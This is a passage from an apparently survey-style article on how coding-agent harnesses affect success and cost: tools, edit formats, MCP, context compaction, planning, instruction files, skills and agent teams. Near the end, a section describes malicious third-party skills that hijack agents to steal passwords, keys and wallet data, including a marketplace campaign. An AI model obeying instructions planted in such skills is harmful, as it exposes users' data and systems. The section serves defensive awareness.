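Mistral's results show that general ability isn't the whole explanation. With the full tool set, it matched the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench, but it lost 23 points without it. About a third of its bash-only runs on SWE-bench ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2 percent of runs with the full tools. On Terminal-Bench, where Mistral already did most of its work through bash, it lost nothing. The loss seems to depend on how well a model's training prepared it to do a particular job in the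 shell. Besides removing tools, Fan and colleagues changed the instructions and removed the automatic error checks after each edit, which were similar to SWE-agent's linter.

Removing tools hardly affected success for two widely used products. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 computation tasks of their own, with three attempts at each. They tested each product with three tool sets: the default, bash with some read-only tools, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code. For both products and both kinds of task, the pass rate with the single tool was within 3 points of the rate with the cheaper of the other two sets, and none of these differences was significant.

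Costs moved much more. The table compares the single code tool with whichever of the other two tool sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% |

On SWE-bench, Codex made about 18 model calls per task with or without the code tool, but with it Codex combined several lookups into one script and printed less. Its longest outputs (the 99th percentile) fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, which raised its output by 40 percent. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed in at least some runs. On tasks it solved with every tool set, the cost gap was only 4.1 percent. One caveat to the Codex results is that its patch tool can't be turned off, so Yang, Yu and Desell could only instruct the model not to use it. According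 to their logs, the model rarely used the tool after being told not to.

### Edit formats

An edit tool has to turn the change the model describes into an exact change on disk. When the description doesn't match the file, the harness rejects the edit, and the model may spend many steps retrying a fix that was already correct.

*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Bölük, 2026) compared three edit formats on 16 models. Codex's patch format lists removed and added lines under strict rules. The replacement format, which Claude Code uses, requires the model to reproduce the old text exactly, including spaces. Bölük's own format, hashline, gives each line a label, such as `2:f1`, made of its line number and a short code computed from its content. The model identifies the lines to replace by their labels, so it doesn't have to copy them. If the file has changed since the model read it,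 the codes no longer match and the harness rejects the edit.

The 180 tasks came from files in the React codebase, and a program had planted a small bug, such as a swapped operator or a missing check, in each file. Each model attempted every task three times per format. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7 percent with the patch format and 68.3 percent with hashline.

This tenfold gain is real, but few developers could get it. The patch format suits OpenAI's models, and others handle it badly. Half of Grok 4's patches failed, and OpenCode, for example, uses the format only with GPT models. Hashline did as well as the replacement format or better with most models, but the gains were far smaller. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3 percent with hashline, 5 points above its best result with an existing format. The tasks also isolate editing, since the prompt names the file and usually describes the bug. In ordinary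 work, an agent has to find the bug first, which a better edit format doesn't help with.

Bad edits also cost money. Grok 4 Fast produced 61 percent fewer output tokens with hashline because it stopped retrying failed edits.

### Tool protocols and the command line

An agent often needs services outside the codebase, such as GitHub. The harness can provide them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format in which a service publishes a list of its operations. The harness copies their descriptions into the prompt, so the model can use the service even if it didn't learn about it in training. Alternatively, the harness can let the model run an ordinary command-line program, such as GitHub's `gh`, which was usually covered in its training data. MCP prevents failures where the model has no usable command or can't write it correctly, but it makes the prompt longer at every step.

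Estimates of MCP's token use range from 3 to 35 times that of the command line. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, compared the two on one job of six operations, including creating a branch, applying a supplied patch and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge the change). In 13 cases, the same model in the same harness finished the job both ways. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Across repeats of an identical run, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest. Nine of the 13 ratios fall within that range of variation, so the experiment doesn't show that MCP generally uses more or fewer tokens. The choice of harness had a far larger effect, with token counts varying 28-fold among command-line runs.

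The ratio of 29 came from a small Qwen model in Codex, which repeated itself over 108 tool calls and sent 2.4 million tokens. Codex sent the descriptions of all 44 of the GitHub server's tools with every request, so each pointless step resent the whole list. Hermes sends seven tool descriptions and fetches the others when the model requests them. Its successful MCP runs used a third as many tokens as those of the other harnesses, though Hermes also differs from them in other ways.

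Two harnesses without MCP support, Pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment, so MCP was unnecessary for this job. Many other services, though, lack a mature command-line program like GitHub's. MCP and the command line were equally reliable, with three of 19 runs failing on each.

Harnesses can also shorten the tool list by showing the model only the tools that seem relevant. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports a saving of about 32,000 tokens per request in one session with MCP tools attached. With Codex, which has only about nine tools, the same filter saved almost nothing, and it sometimes hid the shell tool. The agent then stopped running commands and asked the user to paste in files.

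### Context management over 100 steps

A long task can fail simply because its history no longer fits in the context window. In the earlier example, the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. This rate is realistic. In *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, Claude's prompts grew by an average of 2,800 tokens per step when the context already held 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and by 1,600 when it held 64,000 to 128,000.

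Without compaction, the 100th prompt has 208,000 tokens, and the harness sends 10.9 million over all 100 steps.

Now suppose that whenever a prompt reaches 100,000 tokens, the harness compacts it to 20,000, made up of the original 10,000 and another 10,000 of summary and recent output.

| Steps | Prompt length | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–46 | 10,000 rising to 100,000 | 2.53 million |
| 47–87 | 20,000 rising to 100,000 | 2.46 million |
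| 88–100 | 20,000 rising to 44,000 | 0.42 million |
| Two calls to write summaries | about 100,000 each | 0.20 million |
| Total | | 5.6 million |

Compaction roughly halves the tokens sent, but the bill falls by less because most of the tokens it removes are repeats that the provider would have charged at the cheaper cached rate. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the input bill falls by about 40 percent, not counting the cost of writing the summaries.

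The effect on success depends on the size of the context window. Without compaction, the run fills a 128,000-token window by step 60 and a 32,000-token window by step 12.

Fan and colleagues tested this with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and five strategies. The simplest lets the run fail when the window is full. The placeholder strategy replaces old tool output with a short note. A variant also stores the output and gives the model a tool for recalling it. The summary strategy has the model summarise the older history. The staged strategy uses placeholders, with recall, when the history passes 60 percent of the usable window, and summarises only if the history still exceeds 85 percent. The table shows the pass rate and mean cost per task on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over their four models.

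| Strategy | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% ($0.31) | 34% ($0.90) | 45% ($1.23) | 48% ($1.42) |
| Placeholders | 45% ($1.29) | 50% ($1.34) | 50% ($1.45) | 51% ($1.55) |
| Placeholders with recall | 46% ($1.32) | 50% ($1.30) | 51% ($1.49) | 51% ($1.55) |
| Summary | 46% ($1.02) | 51% ($1.19) | 51% ($1.47) | 50% ($1.57) |
| Staged | 46% ($0.94) | 49% ($1.14) | 51% ($1.30) | 51% ($1.48) |

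With a context window of 32,000 tokens, any of the four strategies adds about 36 points. At 128,000 the average gain is under 3 points, although the largest Nemotron still gains 5 to 8. The gain shrinks as overflow becomes less common. Without context management, 79 percent of runs overflow the smallest window and 9 percent overflow the largest. On Terminal-Bench the average gain falls from 9.5 points to 2.8. Runs without context management have a low cost in the table only because so many of them end early.

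The choice among the four strategies affects cost more than success. The staged strategy costs the least on average at every window size because cheap placeholders often make a summary unnecessary. The recall tool did not help. No model used it in more than half of the settings that offered it, and placeholders with recall beat plain placeholders in 15 comparisons and lost in 14.

Lewis found the same pattern with a rule that needs no extra model call. Once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness keeps the four newest tool results in full and cuts older ones down to their beginning and end, keeping less of a result the older it is. The table shows how many of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved with and without the rule.

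| Window (tokens) | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Three other models also solved more tasks in the smallest window, with gains of 9 to 31 tasks. But the version of the harness with Lewis's rule also warned the model when it repeated itself and corrected some predictable mistakes in its commands, and Lewis didn't test these changes separately. In the smallest window, the runs with shortened history also lasted longer and sent 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the runs without it, so they used about 27 percent more prompt tokens per solved task.

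Good tools can reduce the need for context management. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that SWE-agent's commands usually return only a few hundred tokens each, so compressing their output later saves little. When a harness cut off a long output and included guidance in the notice, 77 percent of the agents' next actions narrowed the query, compared with 44 percent when it gave no guidance.

### Planning

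In Fan and colleagues' harness, planning means a written list of steps. The harness has the model write a plan before its first action, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and adds the current version to every prompt. This could keep the model from stopping before the work is done or continuing after it is finished.

Without a plan, the smallest Nemotron often stopped early on SWE-bench. Its median run lasted five steps, and 69 percent of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, the median rose to 40 steps, only 28 percent of runs ended without an edit, and the pass rate rose from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. The longer runs raised the cost per solved task from about $0.15 to about $0.36.

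The two strongest models kept testing their fixes for too long after fixing a bug. Planning cut the median run from 108 steps to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by removing these repeated checks. Costs on SWE-bench fell by about 30 percent for both. Pass rates fell by 2.0 and 0.4 points, respectively. Neither drop is statistically significant, but 500 tasks attempted once each are too few to rule out that some of the skipped checks were useful. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut Mistral's cost by 40 percent but the largest Nemotron's by only 4 percent.

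The middle-sized Nemotron had neither problem consistently. Planning made it more expensive on SWE-bench and cheaper on Terminal-Bench, and didn't significantly change its pass rate on either. Fan and colleagues tested only one form of planning, and only with the largest context window and the staged context strategy. A written plan might help more in a small window, where the harness soon removes the model's earlier work from the context, but they didn't test that combination.

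## Experiments on instruction files and skills files

Developers can also change how an agent works without editing the harness's code, by writing instruction files and skills for it. Agents usually follow both, but following them raises the pass rate mainly when they supply a procedure that the model would otherwise get wrong. Instruction files for ordinary bug fixes rarely contain such a procedure.

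### When each file enters the prompt

The harness puts the whole instruction file in the prompt when a session starts and resends it at every step. Most harnesses look for a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers formalised the convention only in August 2025 and that over 60,000 open-source repositories now include such a file. In the twelve projects studied, the files averaged 641 words. A typical file describes the layout of the code, gives the commands for building and testing it, and lists style rules. Several harnesses have a command that makes the model write the file.

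Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, in an engineering post called *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. By the end of that year the format was an open standard, and more than thirty agent platforms have since adopted it, according to Jacob Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*. A SKILL.md file starts with a name and a description, followed by the instructions. For the online store in the earlier example, a developer might write this one:

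```
---
name: add-shipping-rate
description: Add or change a shipping rate in the online store. Use when a task mentions carriers, zones or delivery prices.
---
1. Edit `rates/zones.csv`. Never edit `rates/compiled.json`, which step 2 overwrites.
2. Run `make rates`.
3. Write prices in cents, without tax.
4. Run `pytest tests/shipping`, not the full suite, which takes 20 minutes.
5. If the carrier is new, find its code in `references/carriers.md`.
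```

The harness loads the skill in stages. The token counts below assume four characters per token and a carrier list of 12,000 characters.

| Stage | Text that enters the prompt | When | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | name and description | every session | 37 |
| 2 | the five instructions | when the model opens the skill | 73 |
| 3 | the carrier list | when the model opens that file | 3,000 |

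If the developer put all of this in an instruction file, a 50-step session would send it 50 times, for a total of about 156,000 tokens. As a skill, it adds 1,850 tokens to a session unrelated to shipping. If the model opens SKILL.md at step 10 but doesn't need the carrier list, the total is about 4,800. But the descriptions of a hundred installed skills like this one would add 3,700 tokens to every prompt.

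Most public skills are small and have no third stage. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 767,430 skill folders and found that 60 percent contained only SKILL.md. The median SKILL.md had about 1,200 tokens.

Staged loading saves tokens when most of the installed skills are irrelevant, but it could also affect how well an agent uses a relevant one. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 82 tasks, using two versions of the skills with the same content. One version put everything in a single SKILL.md, and the other used a short SKILL.md that pointed to supporting files. GPT-5.4 in Codex attempted each task five times per version. It passed 29.0 percent of attempts with no skill, 42.0 percent with the single file and 46.1 percent with the staged version.

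The content therefore accounts for most of the gain. The 4.1-point difference between the two layouts has a margin of error of 6 points, so it may be due to chance. With the staged version, the agent opened about four skill files per attempt instead of one, and each attempt cost slightly more ($0.61 against $0.54). Staging was unlikely to save money because every skill in the experiment was relevant to its task.

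### Instruction files in ordinary repository work

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from the twelve Python projects, all of them fairly obscure and all with an instruction file that the developers had already written. Each agent attempted every task once with no file, once with the developers' file and once with a file that it had generated using its maker's recommended command. The pass rates, in percent, were:

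| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Neither the developers' files nor the model-written ones changed the pass rate significantly compared with having no file. The pass rate was 4.2 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, a significant difference (*p* = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as 7 percent, which is the relative improvement. On SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no instruction files of their own, adding a model-written file changed the average pass rate by half a percentage point.

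The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files made tasks 20 percent more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent more expensive on the new tasks. The developers' files raised costs by about 19 percent.

The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when it wasn't mentioned. With a file present, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14 to 22 percent more reasoning tokens.

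Descriptions of the codebase didn't help agents find the relevant files faster. Agents with an instruction file took about as many steps as agents without one to reach the first file that the human developer had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it, although the text was already in its prompt.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated documentation that the agent could read anyway. They deleted all other documentation from the projects and reran three of the four agents. In these runs, the model-written files raised success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. This may explain why some developers report large benefits, since many small projects have hardly any documentation.

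The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from developers' files. The files raised scores by an average of 2.4 points (*p* = 0.21), a result roughly compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6. The hidden tests also check only whether the code works, while much of a typical instruction file concerns naming, style and preferred libraries, so an agent could follow it perfectly and gain nothing on the benchmark.

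*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, with three attempts per condition. In one condition, the prompt always included the full AGENTS.md. In another, the agent could choose when to consult a small wiki about the project.

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
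| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md always in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These numbers are weak evidence by themselves. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were also too easy or too hard for a file to matter, because an agent passed them every time or never.

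Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a request failed. In another, it built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. General notes about a project would not have prevented either mistake. Khatri also reran two near-misses that seemed most related to project conventions, and neither ever passed with the real AGENTS.md.

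Some studies find that instruction files save time. According to Khatri's summary, a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output tokens for Codex-type agents. Costs can still rise, because a file lengthens every prompt even when it shortens the work. The effect also depends on what the file contains. One of Khatri's three projects had a warning in its AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished 23 percent sooner. Only five tasks came from this project, so the time saving was not statistically significant, and Codex showed no such effect. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, most advice on testing raised costs. Removing the sections on testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16 to 21 percent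 with no significant change in its pass rate.

Putting a rule in an instruction file doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it every time. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, which turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with the checks and 67.0 percent with the same rules in the prompt alone. Agents may not even read a rule that is in some other file. In a study of projects with a policy on AI contributions, agents that had no reminder opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs.

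### Curated skills on SkillsBench

Li and colleagues found that skills written or selected by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points. They used the latest version of SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, office work and software engineering. They tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without. Every combination improved with skills, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

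The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least from skills, rising 4.1 points from 16.0 percent of tasks solved. GLM 5.1 went from 32.7 to 58.4 percent, and the strongest model did not gain the most. A skill can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9 percent of tasks with skills, slightly more than GLM 5.1 without them.

The gain also depended on the harness. Li and colleagues ran three models both in their makers' harnesses and in OpenHands:

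| Model | Harness | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |

All three models gained more from skills in their makers' harnesses than in OpenHands. For Opus 4.7, the two harnesses' pass rates were less than a point apart without skills and 8 points apart with them. Comparing harnesses only without skills could therefore miss a difference that matters to developers who use skills. But each pass rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way, and OpenHands may have been at a disadvantage. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked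 184 OpenHands runs with skills and found that the harness had added 48 built-in skills in 155 of them.

Li and colleagues also report that skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. They trace the losses to skills that prescribed a heavier method than the task needed, replaced a good approach the model would have chosen on its own, or relied on a tool that the agent couldn't debug. In the earlier version of the benchmark, which had 84 tasks, skills raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 points but lowered it on 16 tasks.

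These losses may be mostly noise. Each task had 54 attempts per condition, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, is a difference of four attempts. Zhang and Long reanalysed the public results and found no statistically significant loss on any task, but significant gains on 30. A small drop on one task is therefore weak grounds for deleting a skill.

Zhang and Long also found that part of the average gain reflects how the benchmark grades its tasks. On three tasks, where gains averaged 68.4 points, the result depended on a quirk of the grader or on a definition missing from the task. Excluding these three tasks reduced the average gain in their reanalysis from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

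### Skills that models write

Li and colleagues tested whether three agents could write useful skills for themselves, which would largely remove the need for developers to write them. In a first session, each agent read the task and wrote a skill for it without solving the task. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill. All three agents scored lower than they had with no skill, by 8.1 points in Claude Code, 11.3 in Codex and 11.5 in Gemini CLI. In the earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average.

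Bad advice explains some of the failures. In a task about a 3D scan, the agent wrote a skill that described the measurements as millimetres and multiplied by a thousand to convert the units. In the second session, the agent relied on that skill and got the mass wrong by three orders of magnitude. The maintainers later changed the task's grader to accept the millimetre reading, so even this is not a clear example of bad advice.

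Ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues audited showed no sign that the agent had looked at the skill. An unopened skill can hardly explain an 11-point deficit, so some of the deficit must have another cause, perhaps differences between batches of runs. The results show that this way of producing skills failed, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the skills the models wrote.

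Models do better when they write a skill after solving the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected successful and failed runs on selected tasks, had a model write a skill from each batch of five runs, and tested the skills on the same tasks. The table shows pass rates in percent for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agent | Benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
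|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| Codex | SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI | SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |

Skills made from successful runs raised the pass rate by 16 to 29 points, while skills made from failed runs lowered it in every reported case. The gains may not carry over to new tasks, because a skill made from successful runs of a task can contain much of that task's solution.

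The paper's headline gain is far smaller, at 2.8 points, from 59.1 percent without a skill to 61.9 percent with one. It comes from 528 matched sets of runs that Jiang and colleagues used to study how skills work, and combines skills made from successes, failures and mixtures of the two. The complete pass rates, which also cover a third benchmark, show a gain of about 11 points when averaged across the same kinds of skills. The 2.8-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what a good skill can do.

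The matched runs show more clearly what the skills changed. Jiang and colleagues had a model compare each run with a skill to the matching run without one. In 65.7 percent of cases, the skill mainly gave the agent a reliable procedure, such as an order of steps or a set of checks. It supplied a fact the model lacked in only 4.5 percent. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3 percent of runs to 0.2 percent. However, the agent misapplied or ignored the skill in 10 percent of the runs that had one.

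The form of the text mattered too. When Jiang and colleagues gave agents cleaned-up records of the same earlier runs instead of a skill, the success rate was 55.9 percent, about 6 points lower than with the skill. Agents given the records ran out of time more often, probably because the records included so many dead ends.

### Missing procedures and the choice of tasks

Skills help most where a task depends on a specialised method that the model doesn't use by default. One task in SkillsBench requires the agent to identify flood risks from measurements of river flow. Agents without the skill tried thresholds and unsuitable statistical distributions, and passed 1.9 percent of attempts. The skill gave the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the code to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 percent.

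In SkillsBench, skills files helped agents less in software engineering than in natural science. Without skills, agents solved 37.6 percent of the software tasks and 42.0 percent of the natural science tasks. Skills added 11.6 percentage points in software and 28.8 in natural science. The starting points are close, so room for improvement alone doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues attribute it to models being trained on far more material about programming than about, say, processing scientific signals.

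An experiment that left the skill texts unchanged supports this explanation. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), researchers tagged the parts of each SkillsBench skill that a model was unlikely to know already and asked the agent in an added note to pay attention to them. Pass rates rose by 4.8 points on average, and all six agents improved.

Good feedback from tools may also reduce the need for written guidance. Jacob Chacko and colleagues reanalysed 180 runs of an agent on security exercises, with four amounts of guidance. The agent solved 35 of 45 attempts with almost no guidance and 39 of 45 with the most, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that the agent could correct its own mistakes because its tools returned precise, immediate results. This is plausible, but the data hardly test it. The estimated effect of the most guidance ranges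 from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 25, which includes the average gain on SkillsBench, and the agent already solved 78 percent of attempts with almost no guidance. The guidance also wasn't in the form of skills, and the harness loaded all of it at the start.

Task selection affects the average at least as much. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks. Their review rules required tasks to be much easier with skills than without, and they rejected tasks where the results were similar. They also picked skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The 16.6-point gain therefore estimates the effect of good skills on tasks that call for them. A developer who installs a random skill for ordinary work should expect a smaller gain.

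Web development is closer to that ordinary case. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) put skills for web frameworks into the prompts of four models. The share of tasks solved within two attempts fell by 1.3 to 4.2 percent, and token costs rose by 72 to 394 percent. Only 17 to 36 percent of skill-project pairings showed a gain. For some models, irrelevant text of the same length caused most of the loss, so the added length was itself distracting. For others, length made no difference, but the skill's content lowered success slightly. The experiment put SKILL.md in the prompt for every query, so the agents didn't get the main benefit of staged loading.

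The scoring method can also create part of the measured gain. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of model and harness on about 1,000 tasks that a model had generated from 500 public skills. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave each solution two scores out of 100, one for completing the task and one for following the skill's instructions.

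| Model | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Task, without skill | Task, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 18.6 | 25.2 | 45.7 | 50.0 |

Across all the models, skills added 0 to 8 points for completing the task and 7 to 37 for following instructions. The gain in following instructions comes partly from the design of the comparison, because an agent without the skill has never seen the instructions. In one task, the skill required a new command name, and the agent without it used the old one. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors skills. They work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, and so have an interest in the result.

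Still, the split between the two scores helps explain why the studies disagree. Most of the models could already do most of the tasks, and the files mainly changed how the models did them. A benchmark with hidden tests, such as the one Gloaguen and colleagues used, records little of that change, but the change can matter a lot to a company that wants all its code to use the same library.

Most of these experiments also differ from daily use in how the agent gets its skills. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually give the agent the right skill, whereas a real agent has to choose from the skills its user has installed. Shaposhnikov and colleagues even told the agent that the relevant skills were available. Jiang and colleagues tested the harder case by mixing the right skills with irrelevant ones. When the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that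 were right fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent. Task success hardly changed, at 36.4 percent with the smallest pool and 39.3 percent with the largest. Agents often opened the right skill along with many others, and a related skill sometimes helped too.

### Unsafe third-party skills

Installing a stranger's skill is risky because the agent may treat its text as instructions and run any scripts that come with it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that attackers use malicious skills to steal data, take control of the agent or keep access to the system. In early 2026, attackers used ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, to distribute skills that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 of these skills to twelve accounts. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md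 file and an account more than a week old.

Few public skills have been confirmed as malicious, but security weaknesses are common. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed malicious behavior in 157 of 98,380 skills. In another sample of 31,132 skills, about 26 percent had at least one security weakness, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). Automatic scanning helps only partly. The system in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills, and two reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious, so about a third were false alarms. Of those 400, 262 were in registries that already claimed to run security checks. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that a skill written without bad intent can still be dangerous if it gives the agent more authority than the job needs. The harness therefore still needs its own permission rules, even when a scan finds nothing.

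## Several agents working together: experiments and case reports

A harness can also run several instances of a model on one task. In coding experiments, such teams tend to score a few points higher than a single agent and cost about three times as much. When both get the same budget, the single agent usually does as well or better. In the most famous demonstrations, groups of agents wrote a C compiler and a web browser, but these demonstrations didn't include a single agent for comparison.

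### How teams divide the work

Most teams have a lead agent that hands out parts of the task and combines the results, as Claude Code and Codex do with subagents. In teams without a leader, each agent picks a job, works on its own copy of the repository and merges its changes into a shared version. A team can also have one agent write code and another review it. METR's Triframe harness applies the same idea to every action through its advisers and raters.

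One reason to expect a benefit from using several agents is that each has its own context window. The agent in the earlier compaction example sends 10.9 million tokens over 100 steps. Four of these agents taking 25 steps each send 3.4 million in total, because no agent's history gets long. A team that divided the work perfectly could therefore be cheaper than a single agent. Real teams cost several times more, so they must do a lot of work that a single agent doesn't. Some of this extra work is useful, such as searching several places at once or testing code that another agent wrote, and the rest is overhead.

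### Duplicated work, merge conflicts and errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the agents in a team repeat one another. Redundancy ranged from 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means equivalent output. The score measures how similar the agents' texts are in meaning, so it is only a rough guide to duplicated work.

Agents that edit the same code can also make conflicting changes. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of changes that coding agents had proposed at overlapping times. The changes conflicted in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same product and 41.7 percent of pairs from different products. These agents worked independently, so a team with a good plan should have fewer conflicts.

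Git, the program that merges the changes, cannot detect some conflicts. Suppose one agent converts the online store's shipping prices from dollars to cents, while another adds a rule that waives any charge below 5. The edits are in different files, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the store then waives only charges below five cents. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) checks for such failures by running hidden tests on patches that merge cleanly as text.

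Better merging of agents' changes helps only a little. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel without knowing about each other. In one group of tests, they passed 10 percent when the harness simply joined their changes, 14 percent with Git's merge and 16 percent when another model combined the changes. In the other group, they passed 51, 54 and 54 percent. Counting a test as passed if any of the three methods worked gave only 16 and 57 percent.

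Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a coordinator by 4.4. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### One agent and a team on the same budget

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task in rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and the same maximum number of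 steps in total, so each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. The table shows average success rates in percent for two of the four kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
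| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. They did worst on PlanCraft, where a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

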